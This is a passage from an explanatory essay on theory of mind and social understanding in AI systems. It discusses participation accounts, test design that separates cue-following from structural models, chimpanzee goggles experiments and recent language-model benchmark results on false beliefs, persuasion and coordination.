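An AI that had a good model, used it skilfully and was a member of the group would almost certainly pass Dennett's test too. A possible exception is a system that names either Helen or Omar as the person who approves large payments, depending on how the question is worded. Attributing either belief to the system would then do little to help predict its behaviour. Researchers who study theory of mind in language models have proposed coherence, abstractness and consistency as criteria, which would help to detect such failures.

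### Taking part with something at stake

On the most demanding account, understanding a social structure requires taking part in one. Collins, who applied this view to computers in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), starts from the fact that rules don't specify how to apply them. The rule "Ask before spending a large amount" doesn't specify what counts as large, and the answer may change after a bad quarter without anyone announcing it. Collins argues that people keep up with such changes because they live among others who share the practice, and that a computer would have to be part of society in the same way.

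*Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), by the cognitive scientists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, places more emphasis on the interaction itself. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step to the same side, then both to the other, although each wants to get past. Their interaction produces this pattern without either of them planning it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo belong to the *enactive* school, which holds that things have meaning for living beings because living beings must act to stay alive. An office quarrel matters to Tom because he could lose his job or a friend.

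An experiment by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) supports the claim about interaction. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a shared virtual line and felt a touch when it met something. They could meet the partner, a fixed object, or a decoy that copied the partner's movements at a distance, and they had to click when they thought they had met the partner. About two thirds of clicks were correct, although a contact with the partner was no more likely to produce a click than a contact with the decoy. When the partners met, both felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. Their success came from this interaction, not from either person's ability to tell partner from decoy. However, this task is much simpler than understanding a company.

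Collins's own work with the sociologist Robert Evans complicates the idea that understanding requires full participation. They use the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk about a field as its experts do without being able to practise it. Collins had spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves but had never done that kind of physics. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to seven questions with those of a physicist. Seven of the researchers couldn't decide which answers were the physicist's, and the other two chose Collins's.

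Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran imitation games that resembled Turing's. Judges with normal vision mostly couldn't identify colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision, but colour-blind judges usually could identify people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind. The researchers' explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their lives in conversations about colour, while few people with normal vision have spent much time among the colour-blind. Long immersion in how a group talks can apparently replace having the experience oneself. A language model's training on text provides some of that immersion, but Collins means live conversation with people who can correct a newcomer.

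The main objection to the participation account is that outsiders often understand groups they don't belong to. A historian can explain the rivalries of the Roman Senate without ever having a stake in them. Defenders answer that the historian learned what rivalry, favours and disgrace are by growing up in some society. This answer weakens the requirement, because a stake in one group would then be enough to understand another.

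An AI could have an accurate causal model, act skilfully and be easy to interpret as having beliefs, yet have nothing to lose. Defenders of this account would say that such a system predicts the company without understanding it. A higher score on the advice network wouldn't change their minds. They might disagree about an agent that works in the company for years and loses its colleagues' trust when it breaks a promise. Collins's argument allows that such an agent could become a member of the group. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's argument also requires that the loss of trust matter to the agent itself, as it does to a living being that has to keep itself going.

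## How a test can tell cue-following from a structural model

A correct prediction is evidence of a structural model only if a cue-follower would probably have got it wrong. Suppose an AI system reads that Helen, the finance director, has signed an invoice, and predicts that Tom will pay it. It may represent Helen's authority over payments, or it may only link the word "director" with getting one's way. The weight of a result depends on the ratio

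P(result | structural model) ÷ P(result | cue-following)

Here both hypotheses predict the same answer, so the ratio is close to 1 and the answer gives no reason to prefer either.

Sometimes it takes a second experiment to distinguish two hypotheses. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees chose between two food sticks of the same size, one of which looked longer from a competitor's side. They avoided that stick more when the competitor had already chosen than when they were alone, as if they had worked out which one the competitor would mistakenly take. But the chimpanzees also found that stick more attractive, so they might have expected the competitor to share their preference. When the researchers changed the set-up so that neither stick looked better to the chimpanzees, the effect disappeared.

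### Crossing appearance with authority

To apply the principle to social structure, researchers can write short stories about payment requests. They can independently vary whether the sender looks authoritative, with a grand job title and a confident, formal style, and whether the company's rules allow the sender to approve the payment. The system has to predict whether the approval is valid.

| | Sender has the authority | Sender lacks the authority |
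|---|---|---|
| **Sender looks authoritative** | Valid (cue and fact agree) | Not valid (cue and fact conflict) |
| **Sender looks unimportant** | Valid (cue and fact conflict) | Not valid (cue and fact agree) |

A system that applies the rules correctly gets all four kinds of story right. A pure cue-follower gets every agreeing story right and every conflicting story wrong. If *a* is the share of agreeing items in a test, the total score is

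score = a × (score on agreeing items) + (1 − a) × (score on conflicting items)

The table applies this to five imaginary systems. One reverses the cue, treating everything that looks official as invalid, and another uses the rules in half of the stories and the cue in the rest.

| System | Agreeing items | Conflicting items | Total if 90% agree | Total if 50% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
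| Pure cue-follower | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Reversed cue | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Rules half the time, otherwise the cue | 100% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A cue-follower scores 90% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) if the cue and the social structure point to the same answer in 90% of the items. Benchmarks based on ordinary office life will tend to have this problem, because people who look as if they are in charge usually are. Balancing the items helps, but a cue-follower and a guesser would then both score about 50% overall, so researchers need to report the scores for agreeing and conflicting items separately. They also need both kinds of item, since a model that always chose against the cue would get full marks on a test made up only of conflicts. And they need enough conflicts to make lucky scores unlikely, because a guesser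 gets at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) used a test with such an imbalance. In its stories, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The model is told which fruit he likes and what he believes is in each container, and predicts which one he will open. The right answer is "box" in 85% of cases, so a rule that always predicts the nearer container scores 85% while ignoring the character's desires and beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues therefore compared the model's answers with both this rule and a full account of beliefs, desires and the effort of reaching each container. The full account fitted better, which the total score alone could not have shown.

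### Any success can come from a richer rule

A system that passes the conflicting items is not following the rule "obey whoever looks important". It could still be following the rule "obey whoever the company handbook names", which also links an observable feature to a response. If it also passes a test in which the handbook and actual authority differ, a sceptic can propose a longer rule that covers that result too.

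Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli pressed this objection against research on theory of mind in animals, and Povinelli's own experiments show how it arises. *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) recounts that his chimpanzees begged for food from a person who faced them, not from one who had turned away, and did so from the start. They might have known that only the person facing them could see them, or only that people who face you hand over food. But when one person wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore one over the mouth, the chimpanzees at first showed no preference. Povinelli concluded that they were using postures and faces to predict behaviour, without any idea of seeing.

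In later experiments, which gave more favourable results, low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food tended to avoid food that a dominant rival could see. Sceptics proposed that chimpanzees follow an "evil eye" rule and avoid any food that has been in a rival's line of sight. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Kaminski and others tested this with a game in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing among three buckets. Both had watched someone hide one piece of food, but only the chimpanzee had seen where a second piece went. If the competitor had already chosen, out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzee avoided the piece they both knew about, which was probably gone. The evil-eye rule would predict the same avoidance when the chimpanzee chose first. But a sceptic can replace that rule with another, that rivals take food they were facing when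 someone hid it.

Povinelli now thinks that no experiment of this type can settle the debate. An animal that reasons about what others see must first represent things it can perceive, such as eyes, postures and barriers. In his view, those representations are always enough to explain what the animal does, so the experiment gives no reason to add a representation of seeing. He calls this the *Asymmetric Dependency Problem*, because thoughts about unobservable states depend on perceptual representations but not the other way round. Better controls don't remove the problem, because the animal must still recognise enough of the situation to know what to do, and it could be following a rule based on whatever it recognises.

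The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an *intervening variable*, a single internal state that many cues feed into and many responses draw on. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes this proposal as the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept. If six cues each affect five responses, separate rules require 6 × 5 = 30 links, while a single intervening state requires only 6 + 5 = 11. The more combinations an animal handles without practice, the less plausible the 30 separate links become. But a sceptic can still say that the intervening state stands for "has an unobstructed line to the food" and not for "sees the food".

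### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in which the animal would have seen no relevant behaviour from which to form a rule. In the version that Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on the goggles, and the chimpanzee can beg from either. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it can't have learned that people with red rims respond to begging and people with blue rims don't. If it begs from the person who can see, it has apparently used its own experience with the goggles to work out what that person can see.

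Infants of 18 months passed a version with blindfolds, after trying them on and finding that they could see through some of them. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) adapted this version for 25 chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary, using masks instead of blindfolds. An experimenter held a mask to her face and turned towards an object, and the researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee looked there too. The chimpanzees looked where she turned in about 60% of trials, whether or not they had been able to see through that kind of mask themselves.

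In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while an experimenter sat opposite and pulled back any food she saw them reach for. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a mesh lid that the chimpanzees could see through when it was raised but that looked opaque from their side when it was shut. The experimenter could see through the mesh whether it was raised or shut. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box in about 56% of trials, a small but statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. They showed no preference for an opaque box over a transparent one when the experimenter left the room, and they didn't improve with practice, as they should have if they were learning from the food they lost.

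Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a false-belief task. They let 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans experience a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through at close range. The apes then all watched the same video, in which a man saw someone in an ape costume put an object in one of two boxes. The man hid behind the barrier, and the costumed figure moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached out between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. Kano and colleagues calculated

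bias = (time on original box − time on other box) ÷ (time on both boxes)

Apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked longer at the original box, where the man would wrongly expect to find the object. Apes that had learned that it was see-through showed no reliable preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033). Both groups watched the same video, so the man's behavior can't explain the difference. However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and gave no usable data, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Other researchers have had trouble replicating this version of the looking task with people.

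Even a perfectly reliable result would have other possible explanations. The apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied what they already knew about how others behave around such barriers. Karg and colleagues acknowledge a similar alternative for their boxes, but answer that the animal would still have to learn how the lid affects its own view and apply this to somebody else. Kano and colleagues discuss another possibility, proposed by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, that a simple system could record where someone last encountered an object without representing a belief. Such a system would succeed when an object is moved, but should fail when someone is wrong about what an object is.

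The goggles test therefore excludes rules that an animal could have learned by watching others use these particular barriers, but it doesn't prove that the animal has a concept of seeing. Heyes (2015) still recommends the method, together with lifeless control stimuli and tests on species that are unlikely to read minds. If such a species passed, the test would be too easy. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, dogs failed a version of the test with unfamiliar barriers.

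### Four designs for AI systems

The dispute about rules matters less for social structure than for mental states. A sceptic can accept that a chimpanzee tracks lines of sight and still deny that it has any concept of seeing. But an AI system's "rule" is a structural model, as defined here, if it tracks who holds which role, what each role permits and how this changes when somebody resigns, and if it works in new cases. The remaining question is how far the system's success extends beyond the cases it has already encountered.

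New cases are hard to find for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The false-belief task dates from the early 1980s, and the training data may include many versions of it along with the answers. Researchers call the leakage of test items into training data *contamination*. There are four ways to create cases that a model is less likely to solve with memory and surface cues alone.

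The simplest test changes one detail of a story at a time. If Helen has signed an invoice for €60,000, renaming the supplier or reordering the sentences should not affect the system's prediction that Tom will pay, but the prediction should change if Tom learns that Nina typed Helen's signature. A system needs to pass both halves, because one that ignores every change will pass the first and one that reacts to every change will pass the second.

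Passing such a test shows that the system's answers depend on the right features, at least among those the researchers varied. If the system gives the original answer after a change that matters, it may be repeating a story it has memorised. To guard against this, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used 12 false-belief stories in 16 versions each, varying whether the character saw the object move, how the question was worded, and in what order the locations appeared. They also searched the training data of two openly documented model families and found none of the stories.

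Their results also show how the wording of a question can mislead. In half the versions, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Marta thinks the book is in the …". People seldom say "Marta thinks" when they know Marta is right, so the phrase hints that she is wrong. Across the models tested, the phrase improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true ones, much as the reversed cue does in the table above. In a test with only false beliefs, the effect of this hint would have looked like understanding.

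Researchers can test whether a system relies on familiar cues by describing a group with invented customs. In an imaginary guild, for example, apprentices have the title of Grand Warden, and the member who most recently lost an argument decides how to spend the money. If asked who controls the budget, a system that relies on familiar cues will pick a Grand Warden. Nothing in its training links losing an argument with control of a budget, so those cues don't lead it to the right answer.

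The questions should require the system to combine customs, because it could answer "Who decides?" by copying a sentence from the description. If Ana loses an argument to Ben on Monday and Ben loses one to Carla on Tuesday, who can buy a boat on Wednesday? A correct answer (Ben) shows that the system can build a small model from a description and use it, but not that its model of real companies is accurate. The customs must also differ from familiar ones in more than name. If "Grand Warden" just replaces "chief executive", the system can translate the story back into a familiar one. A wrong answer may only mean that the system lost track of a custom or treated the description as a joke, which researchers can check by having it restate the customs first.

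Muchovej and colleagues used a related method, pairing their story about fruit with one about a film festival. A nearby box became a film starting in 5 minutes, a distant basket became one starting in 90 minutes, and likes and beliefs about fruit became likes and beliefs about genres, so each situation in one story has a counterpart in the other. GPT-4o's predictions for the two stories had a correlation of only 0.48, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it lacked an abstract model. However, 50 steps and a long wait may not put people off equally, so someone who understands other minds very well might also answer somewhat differently in the two stories.

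**Asking about people who saw nothing.** An event can affect someone who knows nothing about it. Suppose Omar may approve payments of up to €50,000, and Helen withdraws this right in a letter that only the two of them see. An hour later Omar approves an invoice for €30,000 and sends it to Tom. Tom will probably pay, because he has no reason to doubt the approval, but the payment is not authorised. Systems that track different things will give different pairs of answers:

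| What the system tracks | Will Tom pay? | Is the payment authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and roles | Yes | No |
| Beliefs only | Yes | Yes |
| Roles only | No | No |

Ties between people allow a similar test. Suppose Tom is loyal to Marta, and Omar breaks a promise to her in private. Tom should treat Omar as usual until Marta tells him about it, and more coldly afterward. A system that only links broken promises with anger will predict coldness at once. To predict Tom's behavior both before and after he finds out, a system has to combine his loyalty to Marta with what he has heard.

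Secrets in fiction usually come out, so a system may wrongly predict that Tom finds out because it has read many such plots. It may also interpret "How will Tom treat Omar?" as a question about the eventual outcome. Researchers can reduce both problems by specifying the hour in question and stating that nobody has spoken to Tom. A memorised plot could explain one correct answer, but it would be a poor explanation for correct answers across many different networks of ties.

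**Changing an internal representation.** Researchers can look for Whiten's intervening variable directly in a language model by searching its internal activity for a pattern that differs between stories in which Helen approves payments and stories in which Omar does. They then change the pattern from "Helen" to "Omar" without changing the text. If the model uses the pattern to represent authority, several predictions should change together, such as whom Tom contacts and whose holiday delays the payment, but predictions about friendships should stay the same.

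This set of changes would be strong evidence that the model represents authority and uses it, because separate rules tied to the words of the text would not all change together. The evidence is weaker if the researchers look at only one answer, because the altered pattern might make "Omar" more likely everywhere, including in answer to a question about who has a birthday. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used an intervention of this kind to trace their models' behaviour to a pattern for "think", so the method can reveal cue-following as well as a structural model. If nothing changes, the researchers may have found the wrong pattern, the model may store the same information in several places, or it may be repeating a memorised answer that doesn't depend on the pattern.

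### When a failure means little

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who misreads a date and approves the wrong invoice still knows how approvals work. The chimpanzees in Uganda may also have known more than they showed. All but one of those in the box experiment had already taken part in the mask experiment, so nearly the same animals failed one test of the ability and passed another. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a gaze too automatically for the mask test to measure what they know. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* found no sign that chimpanzees used what they had seen of a computer-animated competitor's preferences, but the researchers could not rule out that the training had been too short or too dull.

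Test items that can't be solved from memory or cues are often long and strange, so they also test reading and attention. Suppose an AI system has a perfect model of how approvals work, but each item depends on three facts in a long story and the system picks up each fact correctly 80% of the time. It will have all three right in 0.8³ = 51% of items. If it falls back on the sender's appearance in the rest, it will score 51% on conflicting items and 100% on agreeing ones. The system that uses the rules only half the time gets almost the same scores, but this system's weakness is in reading.

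Researchers can separate the two by also asking who signed, what the limit is, and whether anyone has changed it. They can then look only at the conflicting items for which the system got all these facts right. A system with a good model should do well on these items, while a cue-follower that reads carefully will still score 0%. Human scores are another useful check. In an earlier study that used the same stories as Kouwenhoven and colleagues, people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so a system that misses one in six is doing about as well as they did.

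A believer can blame any failure on an awkward test, just as a sceptic can explain any success by a richer rule. Povinelli complains that his colleagues dismissed his chimpanzees' failures as "negative evidence" because, they argued, chimpanzees show their abilities only when they compete. He says the team that had promoted this idea most strongly later found that competition made no difference in such experiments. Anyone who blames the test should therefore predict which change to it would lead to success. If an AI system fails because the stories are long, for example, it should succeed when researchers shorten them but keep the conflict between appearance and authority.

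## Whether language models have a working model of other minds

Researchers first tested language models for theory of mind with written versions of the false-belief task, and the models soon did well. Michal Kosinski published some of the best-known results in 2024. That year, James Strachan and others gave GPT models and people a wider range of tests. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. GPT-4 beat people at working out what a speaker was hinting at and at explaining why characters in stories behaved as they did. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, scoring about 60% against their 90%. In a typical faux pas story, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's party, which Helen's husband has planned as a surprise. GPT-4 tended to notice that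 such a remark could offend, but not to infer whether the speaker knew this.

Scores from this period depended heavily on the version of the test. Another group found that GPT-4 understood only about 67% of hints, while Strachan's group had measured nearly 100%. Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023 on a longer faux pas test and found its accuracy close to that of humans, although on some tests up to 42% of its answers contained a hedge such as "maybe".

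Tomer Ullman (2023) and Natalie Shapira and others (2024) showed that models could answer a question about a story correctly, then get it wrong when a small detail changed. For example, making a box transparent can reverse the right answer because the character can then see what is inside. A model that relies on how such stories usually go will miss this.

Later work used better-controlled stories and still found that wording matters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, whose finding about the word "thinks" came up in the discussion of test design, compared 17 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network. Larger models did better when a character's belief was false and worse when it was true. The effect is easy to see in the largest version of OLMo 2, a fully documented model, at the end of its first stage of training:

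| | Question says where the character "thinks" the object is | Question says where the character goes to get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief is false** | 98% correct | 83% correct |
| **Belief is true** | 35% correct | 75% correct |

Training the models to follow instructions weakened the effect of the word, but training them to reason at length strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think associations with the word interfere with whatever reasoning about beliefs the models do. They don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind, and they cite research in which the same word shifted people's answers in a similar way.

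### Three properties of a theory

Muchovej and colleagues argue that a theory of mind should have the properties of a theory. It should be *coherent*, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict what people do. It should be *abstract*, applying the same principles to fruit and to films. And it should be *consistent*, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

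The test of coherence was the comparison described earlier, in which a full account of beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's predictions best. It covered all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in the story about the man with the box and the basket of fruit, and GPT-4o passed. The full account also fitted best in the matching story about a film festival, but less closely than in the first story, and the second-best account there left out beliefs.

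Muchovej and colleagues tested abstractness by comparing GPT-4o's answers across the two stories. They also told it what the man had done and asked it to work out his state of mind.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two stories |
|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. The low figure for desires is hard to interpret because in most situations the man opens the nearby box whatever he likes. His choice therefore reveals little about his tastes, and an observer has to rely on general assumptions. The observer might reasonably assume that most men like apples but not that most men like romantic films.

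The consistency test compares predictions with inferences within a single story, so differences between fruit and films can't affect it. Bayes' rule shows which inferences fit a given set of predictions. Suppose a model is told that Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. It predicts a 90% chance that he will cross the room if he believes the box holds only oranges, and a 5% chance if he believes it holds apples or both fruits. If the three beliefs are equally likely at first and Jason then crosses the room, the model should assign a 90% probability to his believing that the box holds only oranges (0.90 ÷ [0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05]). GPT-4o's inferences did not match its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also ran a more lenient test, in which they gave GPT-4o the state of mind it had inferred from an action and checked whether it would then predict that action. GPT-4o fell short on this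 test too, in both stories.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o had no single theory linking minds to actions. However, the researchers report no human scores, so it is unclear how close to perfect consistency a person would come. They also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They expect other language models to do no better, because such models have trouble recovering causes from statistical patterns, but they did not test any.

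### Creating a belief

In the experiments so far, the model reads a story and answers questions about it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a list of beliefs and facts to bring about by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals concerned what one person believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three such situations.

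Asking a model to act so that someone forms a particular belief tests more than asking it what that person believes. A model can guess where Olivia thinks the laptop is when there are only a handful of rooms, but a random series of moves will rarely produce the intended belief. The model also has to work backwards from that belief to the events that would cause it. And although it can answer questions one at a time, it has to consider its goals together, because a move that achieves one may prevent another. For example, if Liam has to enter the break room to see the laptop, he will also see who else is there.

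Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, made up of 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each. Each task also had a set of ordinary questions about a story in which the same goals had come true. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs. The human figure is inferred from the published variance.

| | Answered all the questions correctly | Created all the beliefs |
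|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | about 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. Four models answered the questions about equally well, but three of them did far worse when they had to act, so a test with questions alone would have missed the largest difference between the four. True beliefs were easier for both the models and the people to create than false ones, which also require keeping someone from seeing something.

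The comparison was fairly generous to the human participants. They used a visual interface, after a pilot in which people did unexpectedly badly with text alone, and anyone who failed two simple practice tasks was excluded. But the participants were recruited online and earned about £9 an hour, and Slater and colleagues expect that more experienced or motivated people would do better.

Slater and colleagues also found that GPT-5's overall pass rate varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points against about 1. They suggest that the models may rely more on associations with particular words and less on a single general ability. But with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for GPT-5, so the variation is weak evidence about GPT-5 in particular. The evidence is stronger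 for the models as a group, which did significantly worse in the wedding reception setting than in the government building.

GPT-5's results on individual tasks are more puzzling. It created the beliefs in 82% of the tasks where it had answered the questions correctly and in 73% of the tasks where it hadn't. If it failed because it couldn't grasp a particular arrangement of beliefs, it should usually have failed both versions of the task.

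The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and notice everything in the room, so a fixed recipe (show the object, send the witness away, move the object) would create many of the simpler false beliefs. Slater and colleagues accept that shortcuts could explain some of the results. A recipe is a less plausible explanation when the goal combines several people's beliefs, because the order of the moves has to suit all of them.

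### Describing a mind and adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the terms *literal theory of mind*, for the ability to predict what others will do, and *functional theory of mind*, for the ability to adapt to them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player uses the first to predict that an opponent will choose rock and the second to respond with paper. They found that many open models were good at predicting but had trouble adapting, even to partners who behaved in very simple ways.

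The gap can also appear between questions about a character's state of mind and questions whose answers depend on it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks about a character's state of mind, what the character will do, and whether the action was reasonable. If Nina has forged the signature on an invoice, the questions might be whether Tom knows this, whether he will pay, and whether he was wrong to pay. To answer the last two, a model has to take Tom's ignorance into account without being reminded of it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses the same questions and three other benchmarks, so researchers were still treating this as an open problem in October 2026.

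In real conversations, a speaker often has to find out what the other person thinks before using that knowledge. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a persuasion game. The persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C, and knows how each proposal affects three things, including the speed of AI development and public trust. The target knows only some of these nine facts and initially prefers C. It will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but to B if it learns all nine, so the persuader has to decide what to leave out.

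The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in half the games and had to ask about them in the other half. The table shows how often the target chose A.

| | Target's knowledge and values revealed | Target's knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|
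| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

Telling the target facts at random would work at most about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask. It asked the target fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, had found the same pattern in o1-preview, an older model, so the problem persisted through at least one generation of improvement.

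Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 may only associate observable features with one another. Their own results give some reason to doubt this account of o3. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it worked out which facts would change the target's choice and which to hold back almost three times as often as people did. This looks like reasoning from beliefs and desires to a decision. o3 may have lacked the habit of gathering missing information before it spoke. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits on planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner, could also explain the result.

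In two further experiments with people instead of the program as targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, but the difference was significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues take this to show that persuasion doesn't require explicit reasoning about the other person's mind. Human targets may also volunteer information that the program withheld, which would let o3 skip the part of the task it was bad at.

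GPT-5, released later in 2025, did better in games that require a player to adapt. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The program adjusted to how the player was likely to respond. GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points per round and people averaged 0.545, with no reliable difference. The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters for the moves, played against opponents that differed in depth of reasoning. The simplest opponent didn't anticipate the player, and the most sophisticated one anticipated a player who was trying to anticipate it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell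 slightly and GPT-5's rose.

A single instruction also made a large difference in the games. Without it, GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and earned 0.371 points per round. When it had to predict the employer's choice first, its score rose to 0.556, about the same as the human score. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 could model the employer but didn't do so unprompted. However, the same instruction also raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Gemini probably benefited just from varying its choices. The opponents were also programs, so a player could have succeeded by being good at spotting patterns in a series of moves, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

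A coordination game shows more directly whether a model keeps track of who knows what. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two copies of the same model play different people, for example a tailor and a surgeon, and try to choose the same word without communicating. Their options are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other:

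- If both know who the other is, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows who the other player is, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, each should ignore their own profession and choose "bicycle".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly 100% of games in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, did so in 20% to 30% of games in the second. In the third, nearly all of them failed unless they were instructed to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that reminder. Players usually chose the word that fitted their own profession, as if the other player could see it too. The games used only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it had generated them. Rocca and colleagues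 have not yet tested people, so it is unclear whether two strangers would settle on "bicycle".

The most discouraging result comes from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which put two or more AI agents in a simulated house and set them tasks they could only complete together. Each agent had private information and could send a limited number of messages. In one failure, an agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge.

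This contrast exaggerates the gap between knowing and acting because it compares success in three attempts out of three with an average over single attempts. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time, roughly the average here, would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000. The gap on single attempts is still large (5% for acting and 45% for answering), but the way the tasks were made contributed to it. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that a few current models had failed to complete, and two of those models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were among the seven tested. On the standard half, where such examples were slightly less common, acting and answering had almost equal averages, both about 19%, and both Gemini models scored higher on acting than on answering.

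The agents probably failed because they did not coordinate, since Juneja and colleagues removed any task that the agents could not complete even when each had all the information. The researchers attribute 37 of the 40 failures they examined to problems such as withheld facts and messages sent to the wrong partner. *ToMAS* (2026), a study of failures in teams of AI agents, suggests that poor coordination also causes some failures in practical use, while others come from badly designed tools or procedures.

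### Many narrow skills or one model used unevenly

These results have two possible explanations. Language models may have many narrow skills, each tied to a type of story or task, that together look like theory of mind. Or they may have a general model of what people know and want, but apply it only in some situations. Either would produce uneven results, but a reminder to consider the other person should help a system that has a general model and isn't using it, while it shouldn't help much on an unfamiliar task if the system has no suitable skill.

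The evidence that these skills are narrow comes largely from models that have since been replaced. The 2024 version of GPT-4o failed the tests of abstractness and consistency, and o3, from April 2025, failed to ask before persuading. Most of the failures on altered false-belief stories come from even older models, apart from those of the open models. Whether current systems share these weaknesses is unclear. GPT-5 did well at creating beliefs and anticipating opponents, but neither experiment repeated the tests that GPT-4o and o3 had failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in the experiments described here, still had trouble with some tasks that involved other players' ignorance.

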